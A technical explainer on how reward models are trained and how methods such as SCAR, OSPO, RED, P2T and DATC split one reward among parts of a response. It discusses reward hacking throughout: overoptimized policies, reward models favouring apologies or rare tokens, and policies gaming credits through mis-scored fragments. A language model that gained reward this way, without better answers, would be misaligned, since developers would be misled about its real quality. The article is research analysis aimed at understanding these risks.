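# Reward hacking through attribution: scoring masked and partial text with reward models

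## Reward models, credit assignment and the problem of altered text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model produces one number for a complete answer, but some researchers want a separate reward for each phrase or sentence. One way to get this is to delete or mask parts of the answer, run the reward model on what remains, and infer from the changes in score what each part contributed. Dividing a model's output among the parts of its input is called attribution. However, the reward model was trained only on complete answers, so its scores for altered text may be wrong. If those errors carry over into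 the rewards for the parts, the language model could learn to increase its reward without improving its answers.

### Training a reward model

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. The language model writes several responses to a prompt x, and human labelers or another AI model mark the ones they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each ranking gave one comparison for every pair of responses, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

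Developers then take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and substitute a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers with the labelers' choices. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it makes the probability that a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l depend only on the difference between their scores:

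P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score difference of zero means even odds that the labeler prefers either response, and a difference of 2 means a probability of about 88% that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the comparisons, where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l is the other. The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower.

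The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. This choice doesn't affect comparisons between complete responses, but it matters more when the score of an empty response is used as a measure of its value.

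The loss also doesn't address unfinished text. The usual reward model reads the response from left to right and gives its score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that training discards the network's outputs at earlier positions. He trained seven reward models in the standard way and had each pick the better of two responses. They were right 84% to 94% of the time at the final token, but only 48% to 60% of the time when he read the output halfway through, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a reward model has no mechanism for rejecting text unlike its training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes it as assigning a number to any text.

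### Training a policy against it

In the next stage the language model, which the field now calls the policy, writes responses to new prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise their scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty encourages variety in the policy's writing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, adds that it keeps the policy from producing outputs "too different from those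 that the reward model has seen". An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), describes staying within the range where the reward model is valid. So the KL penalty partly guards against reward-model error, and it applies to the text that the policy writes.

Most of the algorithms that adjust the policy are policy-gradient methods. They raise the probability of each token in proportion to how well things went after the policy chose it. The simplest measure of this is the reward-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the response. It excludes earlier rewards because the token cannot have caused them.

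Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, compares the reward-to-go at each token with a forecast of it from a separate network, the value function. The reward-to-go minus the forecast is called the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Most implementations smooth the advantage estimate by averaging over forecasts made at several later tokens. PPO also stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the response was generated, which limits how far a single batch of responses can move the policy.

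Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, does not use the value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 1, 3 and 3, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. When rewards are given for each step, GRPO normalizes them and sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow, which is again a reward-to-go.

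### One score for many tokens

When the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, the reward-to-go is the same at every token, apart from the KL terms. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute slow convergence, noisy gradients and sometimes a worse final policy to this. Their paper, *SCAR*, proposes dividing the score among parts of the response. Suppose a response contains one excellent sentence and one false one, and scores slightly above average. GRPO makes both sentences more likely. It can separate them only over many samples in which they appear alongside different sentences. PPO's value function can separate them sooner, but it has to learn its predictions from the same final scores.

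Credit assignment is the problem of working out which choices led to the outcome, and it gets harder as the text gets longer. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts typical responses at around 500 tokens in early RLHF and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics. Runs in which agents use tools over many turns can exceed 100,000 tokens. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on the third turn, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

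Researchers are therefore interested in dense rewards, which arrive at many points in a response. Human annotators can grade intermediate steps, but this is expensive. A second language model can act as critic, but then the signal is only as good as the critic. Attribution could avoid the need for either, because it divides up the score that the reward model already gives.

### Reward hacking in its familiar form

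Reward hacking means gaining reward without the quality the reward is meant to measure. Definitions vary in strictness. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behavior that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, requires only high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. The looser definition is better suited to rewards for parts of a response. A policy that pads its answers with harmless filler because filler earns credit may do little damage to quality, but the reward still goes to the filler instead of the content that makes the answers good.

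Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the familiar form of reward hacking. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty's). The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point makes the policy worse. The KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better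 with the penalty than without it, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Results from a synthetic judge may not hold for people, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already found the same pattern with human labelers. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavy optimization the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds this pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

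The flaws that policies exploit in this way are often mundane. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because reward-model training accidentally made those tokens score well. In both cases, a person can find the apologies or repeated tokens by reading the policy's responses.

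### The Shapley value

To divide a score among the parts of a response, several methods borrow from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together should share it. The players here are segments: tokens, phrases or sentences. A coalition S is a set of segments that stay in the response while the others go, and v(S) is the reward model's score for the text that results. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives segment i the credit

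φ(i) = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the number of segments and |S| the number in the coalition. The second bracket is the change in score when segment i joins S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the credit is the average amount that a segment adds, taken over every order in which the segments could arrive.

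The formula is appealing because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the full score minus v(empty), the score when every segment has been removed. Symmetry gives equal credit to segments that contribute equally to every coalition. The null player property gives zero credit to a segment that never changes any score. Linearity means that if a score is the sum of two others, each segment's credit is the sum of its credits under those two scores. Efficiency matters most for training because it makes the credits a division of the original reward, apart from the constant v(empty).

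Take a prompt that asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a response in two segments, with invented scores:

| Segments kept | Text scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | −2 |
| A | "It opened in 1932." | 3 |
| B | "I hope this helps!" | 0 |
| A and B | "It opened in 1932. I hope this helps!" | 4 |

If A is added first, it raises the score by 5, and B then raises it by 1. If B is added first, it raises the score by 2, and A then raises it by 4. The averages are 4.5 for the fact (A) and 1.5 for the pleasantry (B), and they sum to 6, which is 4 − (−2), as efficiency requires.

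The reward model's arbitrary zero point affects the credits when v(empty) is fixed instead of measured. Cao and colleagues define v(empty) as 0 so that the credits sum to the full score. In the example, that would lower both credits by 1, to 3.5 and 0.5. Adding 10 to all the reward model's scores would not change the Bradley–Terry training loss, but it would raise each segment's credit by 5 if v(empty) stayed at 0. The credits would not change if v(empty) were measured by the same reward model.

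### Text that the policy never wrote

Only one of the four texts in the table is the policy's response. A response split into ten segments has 1,024 coalitions, and only one of them is the complete response. The others are fragments that the attribution method creates by removing segments, and most are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Zhang (2025), a co-author of SCAR, criticizes earlier dense-reward methods in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* for scoring partial sequences, which lie outside the reward model's training distribution. He presents SCAR as the remedy because it credits the parts of a finished response. But to compute those credits, SCAR also runs the reward model on partial sequences, with blanks in the gaps, and the original paper acknowledges that this step needs care.

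Suppose the reward model overrates the pleasantry "I hope this helps!", giving it 3 on its own instead of 0, perhaps because the phrase appeared mostly at the end of good answers in its training data. If no other score changes, the credits become 3 for the fact and 3 for the pleasantry. They still sum to 6, and the score of the complete response is as accurate as before, but half the reward for answering the question now goes to the pleasantry.

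In familiar reward hacking, the policy writes text that the reward model mis-scores. That text incurs a KL penalty if it is unusual, and anyone who checks the policy's responses can read it. With attribution, the response can be ordinary and its overall score correct, while the reward model mis-scores a fragment of the response that the policy never outputs on its own. No KL penalty applies to the fragment, and ordinary checks do not reveal it. The policy still has some control over the fragments because they are made of segments it chose. Cao and colleagues offer a proof that dividing the reward by Shapley values leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which would limit the harm if it holds in practice. It is unclear whether a policy in training can raise the credit of its segments by writing ones whose fragments the reward model mis-scores, and whether it will learn to do so when this does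 not improve its complete responses.

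## How a single score is split into rewards for parts of a response

Attribution methods start with a finished response and its score and produce a reward for each part. They differ in the text they run through the reward model and in what they do with the numbers that come back. To compare them, take the Sydney Harbour Bridge prompt again, now with a response of three sentences: "It opened in 1932." (A), "It carries trains and cars." (B) and "I hope this helps!" (C). Suppose the reward model scores the possible combinations like this:

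| Sentences kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −2 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 5 |

### Attention weights

Alex Chan and colleagues proposed an early method, attention-based credit, in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). As a reward model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each of the other tokens. According to Cao and colleagues, the method takes these weights from the model's final layer and gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. If the tokens of sentence C held 80% of the attention, C would receive 4 of the 5 points. The reward model processes only the intact response, once, and calculating the credits takes almost no extra computation.

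Cao and colleagues object that attention weights were not designed to measure contribution, and that using only the final layer's weights ignores what earlier layers compute. The weights can't be negative, so they can't mark a phrase that lowers the score. In their example, a film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising a "deeply powerful and moving story". Attention-based credit assigned a large share of the reward to the closing full stop and almost none to important earlier words. Their method, SCAR, assigned negative credit to the words of "disturbing to sit through" and +4.0 to "moving".

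### Scoring combinations of segments

SCAR can produce negative credits because it measures how the score changes when text is missing. It first divides the response into segments, which are single tokens in very short responses, grammatical phrases identified by a parser in medium-length ones, and sentences in long ones. Larger segments require much less compute. On a summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as segments and 7 with phrases.

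For each coalition, SCAR keeps the chosen segments in their original order and replaces the others with empty spaces. The coalition of A and C becomes "It opened in 1932. ____ I hope this helps!" The reward model's score for this text is v(S). SCAR sets v(empty) to 0, so it does not use the −2 in the table.

The Shapley formula then turns these scores into credits. Adding sentence A raises the score by 3 when no other sentence is present, by 3 when only B is present, by 4 when only C is present, and by 4 when both are present. The formula weights these increases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives A a credit of 3.5. The same calculation gives 1.0 to B and 0.5 to C, and the three credits add up to the full score of 5.

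SCAR pays each credit at the last token of its segment and mixes it with the original reward:

R_t = KL term + α × (credit of the segment ending at t) + (1 − α) × r(x, y) if t is the last token

With α = 0.8, the rewards in the example are 2.8 at the end of A, 0.8 at the end of B and 1.4 at the end of C. The 1.4 is made up of 0.4 in credit and 1.0 left over from the original reward. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 for writing positive film reviews and for following instructions. For summarization they used 1.0, so the policy received the reward model's entire score as credits.

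Exact Shapley values need a score for every coalition of segments, and each added segment doubles the number of coalitions. SCAR therefore uses Owen values, which average only over orders of adding segments that keep each group together. For example, four sentences might be grouped into two pairs, {A, B} and {C, D}. The average leaves out the order A, C, B, D because it splits the pairs, so SCAR never has to score A and C without the others. It needs scores for 12 of the 16 coalitions. With nested groups, the number of scores grows with the square of the number of segments instead of exponentially.

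How sentences are grouped can change the credit each one gets. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 only when sentences A, B and C are all present. The Shapley value gives each sentence 1/3. With A and B in one group and C in another, the Owen value gives C 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

The Shapley formula puts most of the weight on partial texts. The weights on the texts that contain a given segment add up to 1, and the full response has a weight of only 1/N, where N is the number of segments. With ten segments, partial texts get nine tenths of the weight.

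### Masking single tokens

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, give a reward to every token. They use two standard tools for explaining a model's output. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of masked versions of the input. Both tools represent each version as a list of ones and zeros, one per token, where a zero means that the token is masked. The reward model scores the resulting texts, and the tool looks for credits φ(i) that come close to reproducing those scores:

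score ≈ φ(0) + Σ φ(i) × z(i), where z(i) is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked

The two tools differ in how much weight they give each masked text in the fit. Like SCAR, the method uses Owen values in practice to limit the number of masked texts. Owen values don't equal Shapley values in general, as the three-sentence case above shows, although Koo and colleagues state that they do.

The paper illustrates the calculation with the response "I like apples", which scores 2.1. The response scores 0 with every word masked, 1.2 with only "apples" left, and 0.9 with only "I like" left. The scores of all eight masked versions give credits of 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples".

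These credits are not yet the rewards. A softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, here about 21%, 29% and 50%. Multiplying by the score of the full response gives rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The policy finally receives a mixture:

reward = w₁ × share × r(x, y) + w₂ × r(x, y), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The second term keeps part of the original reward. Some versions of the method add further terms for LIME or attention weights.

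Koo and colleagues choose the weights by Bayesian optimization, a search method suited to settings that take a lot of computation to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. They ran 25 trials, five to cover the range of settings and 20 chosen by the search. In each trial, they trained the policy briefly on 80 samples and measured its average reward on held-out prompts. This gives some protection against bad credits because the search favors weights that lead to high scores for complete responses, but it can't reveal flaws that those scores share.

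When the score is negative, the softmax gives the largest penalty to the word that contributed most. Suppose every score in the "I like apples" example were 5 points lower, a shift that makes no difference to preference training. The credits would stay the same, but the full response would now score −2.9, and "apples", which contributed most, would receive half of that, −1.45.

### Keeping neighboring segments together

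A coalition such as A and C leaves a gap in the middle of the response. In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) avoid such coalitions. They developed their method, OSPO, mainly for shopping searches, where a language model rewrites a customer's query, a retrieval system looks up products, and the reward measures how well the retrieval system ranks the relevant ones. The segments are phrases of the rewritten query, and OSPO scores only runs of consecutive segments, up to eight in the main experiments. It joins the segments of a run directly and puts nothing in place of the rest. Nath and colleagues argue that skipping middle segments would produce "fragmented queries that may confound reward evaluation".

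A segment's credit is the average change in score from adding it to the empty coalition or to an unbroken run of segments next to it. The empty coalition again counts as 0. In the bridge example, A adds 3 to the empty coalition, 3 to B, and 4 to the run of B and C, so its credit is 3.33. B gets 1 and C gets 0.33.

The paper calls these Owen values and says that they keep the efficiency property, but the credits in this example add up to 4.67 instead of 5. Only the credits of A and C use the score of the complete response. Removing B would leave a gap, which the method does not allow, so B's credit depends entirely on partial texts. In longer responses, the same is true of every segment except the first and the last.

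OSPO uses the credits to rescale the GRPO advantage. Each token's advantage is

A_t = Â × (credit of token t) / (average credit of the response's tokens)

where Â is the advantage of the whole response. If the three sentences are equally long, the multipliers are 2.14 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.21 for C. They average 1, so the response as a whole gets the same push as under GRPO. The credits only decide where that push lands.

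A below-average response causes the same problem as a negative score does with the softmax. If Â is −1, the tokens of A receive −2.14, so training suppresses the best sentence most strongly. Tokens with more credit receive a higher advantage than tokens with less only when Â is positive, although Nath and colleagues say they always do. Negative credits can also pull the average close to zero, which makes the multipliers large. With credits of 2, −1 and −0.5, the average is 0.17, and the multipliers become 12, −6 and −3. The paper includes two variants that limit extreme values. One replaces credits with their ranks, and the other caps the resulting advantages.

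Nath and colleagues compare the credits with how well each phrase retrieves products on its own, as evidence that the credits are sound. The correlation is 0.29, against 0.08 for attention weights. But each phrase's credit is partly calculated from the phrase's score on its own, so some correlation is expected.

### Reading the score as the response unfolds

The method in *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, called RED, needs no blanks or masks. It runs the complete response through the reward model once. Because the model reads from left to right, its internal state at each token depends only on the text so far. RED applies the scoring layer at every position, and each token's reward is the change from the previous reading:

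reward of token t = r(x, y up to t) − r(x, y up to t − 1)

In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8, of which "Yes" receives 0.40.

In the bridge example, the readings at the ends of the sentences are 3, 4 and 5, and the reading after the prompt is −2. The tokens of A therefore receive 5 points in total, and those of B and C receive 1 point per sentence. These rewards add up to 7, the full score minus the score of the prompt alone. Unlike the Shapley value, RED considers only the order in which the policy wrote the sentences. A mixing weight can blend RED's rewards with the original reward, as α does in SCAR, but the paper reports that using RED's rewards alone works well in most cases.

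RED's prefixes are at least text that the policy wrote, in the order it wrote it. But they are unfinished, and Nikulkov found that scores for unfinished responses are close to chance at the halfway point. If the score after "1932" is 2 points too high, the reward for "1932" is 2 points too high and the reward for the next token is 2 points too low.

### Gradients instead of replacements

Testing each token separately would take one pass through the reward model per token, or thousands of passes for a long response. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2T, a method that estimates the results of all these tests at once. P2T was designed for mathematical reasoning and starts from a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step and so normally scores text that stops at the end of a step.

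P2T defines a token's influence as the drop in the step's score when a null token replaces it, keeping the length the same. Wu and colleagues chose the padding token, which normally fills unused positions, after comparing it with alternatives. In the example, replacing "1932" gives "It opened in [padding]."

The reward model never reads this text. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the score with respect to an embedding tells how fast the score changes as those numbers change. Write e(i) for the embedding of the real token, e(null) for that of the padding token and g(i) for the gradient at the real text. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the score as a straight line near the real text, predicts the score after the replacement:

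score with padding ≈ score of the real text + g(i) · (e(null) − e(i))

The influence is the real score minus this prediction, or g(i) · (e(i) − e(null)). The gradient gives the slope at the real text, and the difference between the embeddings gives the direction and distance to the padding token. Together they estimate the effect of replacing the token without actually replacing it. One forward and one backward pass provide the gradients for all tokens.

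The estimate is reliable only if the score changes almost linearly all the way to the padding token, which it may not, because replacing a whole token is a large step. Suppose the slope at "1932" predicts a drop of 2 points, but the score falls by 0.5 early on and then levels off. P2T would overstate the influence fourfold. It avoids running the reward model on unusual padded text, but introduces extrapolation error. Even a perfect extrapolation would reproduce any mistake the model makes on the padded text.

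To turn influences into rewards, P2T drops their signs. Each token's weight is the absolute value of its influence divided by the sum of absolute values in the step, and its reward is

reward of token i = step score × (1 + η × weight of token i), with η = 0.5 by default

Suppose the step "It opened in 1932." scores 0.8, and the influences of its five tokens, including the full stop, are 0.05, −0.10, 0, 0.30 and 0.05. The weights are then 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 0.1. The token "1932" gets a reward of 1.04. The token "opened" gets 0.88, more than "It", "in" or the full stop, even though it was the only one that lowered the score. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the signs, but it performed worse in training. They suggest that the positive and negative terms within a step may not balance.

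P2T adds these rewards to the GRPO advantage. Every token receives the full step score, and attribution determines only an extra amount added to it. Wu and colleagues chose this design because the influence estimates can be noisy. The extra amount is at most half the step score, and it averages 0.5% of that score in a 100-token step. Wrongly assigned credit can therefore distort the rewards much less in P2T than in SCAR with α = 1.

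### Crediting the direction of an update

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients at the intact response. Its method, DATC, estimates whether making a token more likely would raise the reward. This depends on what the policy might have written instead, so DATC uses the policy's probabilities for every candidate token at that position. The policy and the reward model must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

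For each candidate b at position t, DATC uses the gradient to predict the score if b stood there. It subtracts the average prediction, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and calls the difference C(b). The credit of the token a that the policy actually wrote is

d = [p(a) × C(a) − Σ p(b)² × C(b)] / σ

where p is the policy's probability, the sum runs over all candidates including a, and σ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. Suppose that the policy gave "1932" a probability of 0.6 and "1930" a probability of 0.4, and that the gradient predicts a score 2.5 points higher for "1932". Then C is 1 for "1932" and −1.5 for "1930", and with σ = 1, the credit of "1932" is 0.6 − (0.36 − 0.24) = 0.48. A positive credit means that making "1932" more likely should raise the reward.

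Each token's share of the update comes from a softmax of A × d / τ, where A is the response's advantage and τ controls how concentrated the shares are. The method scales the shares to average 1, then multiplies A by each token's scaled share. In the main experiments, no token could receive more than four times the ordinary advantage or less than a quarter of it.

When a below-average response gets a negative total, the methods of Koo and colleagues and of Nath and colleagues penalize its best parts most. Putting A inside the softmax fixes this. When A is negative, the tokens with the lowest credit get the largest weights, so training suppresses the worst parts most. SCAR and RED also avoid the problem because they assign signed credits directly.

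The reward model reads only the response that the policy wrote, but DATC still depends on predictions about altered text. In Hu and colleagues' derivation, C(b) comes from a linear model of what the score would be if candidate b replaced the real token. The alternatives that matter most are words that the policy considered likely, and unlike P2T's padding token, they often make a natural sentence. The prediction may still be wrong, because the reward model doesn't score the alternatives.

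### The texts behind the credits

The table below applies each method to the bridge response. Each word or punctuation mark is one token, for a total of 16. Each sentence is one reasoning step for P2T and one segment for SCAR and OSPO.

| Method | Example of an altered text behind the credits | Number of altered texts | Does the reward model score them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based credit | None | 0 | No |
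| SCAR | "It opened in 1932. ____ I hope this helps!" | 6, plus the empty text, fixed at 0 | Yes |
| Koo and colleagues | "It opened in ____. It carries ____ and cars. I hope this helps!" | Up to 65,535; far fewer with Owen values | Yes |
| OSPO | "It carries trains and cars. I hope this helps!" | 5, plus the empty text, fixed at 0 | Yes |
| RED | "It opened in 1932. It carries" | 15, plus the prompt alone | Yes, during one pass over the full response |
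| P2T | "It opened in [padding]." | 16, one for each token | No, a gradient predicts the change |
| DATC | "It opened in 1930." | One for each alternative token at each position | No, a gradient predicts the change |

SCAR and OSPO differ by only one text here, the one with a gap in the middle, but the difference grows quickly with the number of segments. For ten segments, exact Shapley values require scoring 1,022 altered texts, not counting the empty one. OSPO uses only 52, one for each unbroken run of one to eight segments.

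The last column matters for reward hacking because a reward model that overrates a certain kind of fragment can directly distort the credits of methods that score fragments. This flaw affects P2T and DATC only if it changes the slope of the score at the real response. Attention-based credit doesn't depend on fragment scores, but its shares may have little to do with what caused the score.

### The developers' own caveats

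Several of the papers acknowledge that their credits may be unreliable. Cao and colleagues write that v(S) should ideally be the expected reward when the segments in S stay fixed and the policy fills in the rest, which would give the reward model complete responses to score. They describe leaving those spaces empty as a practical approximation. They also list as a limitation SCAR's assumption that the reward model can score partial sequences meaningfully. They say this may fail with a rule-based model that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, which would have nothing to check in most fragments.

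SHAP and LIME are known to be sensitive to noise, so Koo and colleagues treat their scores as uncertain and use Bayesian optimization. Almost all their variants still gave weight to the token that ends the response. They suspect this happens because the reward model learned to produce its score there. If so, part of the credit reflects how developers train reward models rather than the quality of the text.

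The gradient methods have other weak points. Wu and colleagues warn that P2T is limited by the quality of its process reward model, and recommend checking that model's judgments on the training data if a run becomes unstable. Hu and colleagues prove that DATC's weights improve the predicted reward, but only for a simplified model in which the score is linear and each position can change independently. The RED paper, by contrast, cites earlier theory to argue that even a poor division of the reward can lead to good results.

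Nath and colleagues make the strongest objection to scoring fragments, writing that SCAR needs a reward model that can score partial completions and that standard preference reward models cannot. Their shopping searches avoid the problem because a phrase like "blue midi dress" is a good query by itself.

But they also applied OSPO to summaries of customers' tastes, where most of the reward came from a Bradley–Terry reward model. The segments were the sentences of the model's reasoning, so the reward model had to score runs of sentences taken out of context, which is what they had objected to. They rescaled its scores so that −5 became 0 and 10 became 1. Because they fixed the empty coalition at 0, no text counted the same as a raw score of −5. A lone sentence with a raw score of 0 therefore appeared, regardless of its content, to add a third of a point.

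## How reward models score incomplete, damaged and meaningless text

SCAR, OSPO and the method of Koo and colleagues all assume that a reward model's score for a fragment reflects the fragment's content. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from researchers who were trying either to drop weak responses before the policy had finished writing them or to find out how easily they could mislead a reward model. The texts they scored resemble, to varying degrees, the fragments that attribution methods score.

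A fragment has no agreed correct score, because labelers never rated any. Cao and colleagues describe the closest thing to a standard, an ideal in which a fragment's score is the average score of the complete responses that the policy would write around it. By this standard, a score can fall legitimately because the fragment lacks information, or wrongly because the reward model scores damaged text inaccurately. The attribution literature calls the second kind of error missingness bias when it is systematic. Few experiments separate these two causes of a lower score.

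### Responses that stop early

A response that stops early is only mildly damaged, because the remaining words keep their order and have no gaps between them. RED scores the response up to every possible stopping point, and OSPO scores it up to the stopping points between segments.

In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) needed to score unfinished responses because their method writes a response in blocks and keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each block. To check whether early scores predict final ones, they had the open language model Llama-3.1-8B answer 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic collected for preference training. Each block was 32 tokens long, and responses ran to at most 128 tokens. The correlation between the partial and final scores was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. Kendall's τ, which measures how often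 two rankings order a pair the same way, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Leaving ties aside, this means the partial and final scores ranked 71% of pairs the same way after one block and 92% after three. The researchers call their scorer, DeBERTa-v3-large-v2, a process reward model, but they also describe it as a general-purpose model trained on human preference data, so the result is relevant to ordinary reward models.

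Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a correlation of 0.81 between scores for the first 100 tokens of a response and scores for the whole response. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each instruction in the UltraFeedback dataset, and the reward model ArmoRM scored both versions of each response. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two versions were identical. As the paper points out, these form a straight line in the plot, and they raise the correlation. The 0.97 has a similar weakness, because three blocks cover 96 of at most 128 tokens and the two texts are therefore mostly the same.

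These figures seem hard to reconcile with Nikulkov's, whose reward models were close to chance when he read their output halfway through a response. Two differences may explain the gap. First, Nikulkov read the network's output at an intermediate position, as RED does, and training never shaped that output. The other two teams scored the shortened text as if it were a complete response. Second, Nikulkov compared two responses to the same prompt, while the correlations cover responses to many prompts. Responses to a request for help with a crime, for example, may all score low. A reward model that distinguishes such prompts from others will show a high correlation even if it can't identify which of two responses to one prompt has the better beginning.

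Even a high correlation for a single prompt would not be enough for attribution, because RED and OSPO base rewards on differences between neighboring scores. Suppose a reward model takes 1 point off any response that stops mid-sentence. If every 32-token prefix stops mid-sentence, they all lose the same point and the correlation does not change. But RED would subtract 1 point from the reward for the first token of every sentence and add 1 point to the reward for the full stop, whatever the sentence contained.

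Random scatter causes a similar problem. If prefix scores have a correlation of r with final scores, the part of the prefix score that the final score does not explain has a standard deviation of

s = √(1 − r²) × (standard deviation of the prefix scores)

With a standard deviation of 4 points, s is about 1 point at r = 0.97 and 2.3 points at r = 0.81. The difference between two neighboring prefixes has a scatter of s√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their unexplained parts. At s = 1, this is 1.4 points if ρ is 0 and 0.45 points if ρ is 0.9. In the bridge example, RED gave the sentence about trains and cars 1 point, which a scatter of 1.4 points would swamp but a scatter of 0.45 points would not. Neighboring prefixes share most of their text, so ρ may well be high, but the published correlations aren't enough to determine it.

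### Solutions with half the steps missing

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed larger pieces, using mathematics problems and four reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. In one test, best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. The researchers altered the text before the reward model scored it, then checked whether the chosen solution was right. Keeping the first half of the steps gives the same kind of text as an OSPO run that starts at the beginning, and keeping the second half resembles a run that ends at the last segment.

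The table gives average accuracy in percent over four sets of problems. In the Qwen columns, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 solutions per problem, and in the Llama columns, a 1-billion-parameter model generated eight. The outcome model scores each solution as a whole, and the process models score it step by step.

| What the reward model received | Qwen, 1.5B process model | Qwen, 7B process model | Llama, 8B outcome model | Llama, 8B process model |
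|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the second half of each solution eliminated almost all the benefit of selection for the Qwen solutions, but only a minority of it for the Llama solutions. One likely reason is that the small Llama model's solutions vary much more in quality, so a reward model can often identify a bad one from its opening. The Qwen model's solutions are nearly all competent, so a reward model needs the details to tell them apart. Attribution is more like the harder Qwen case, since it compares texts that differ by a single segment.

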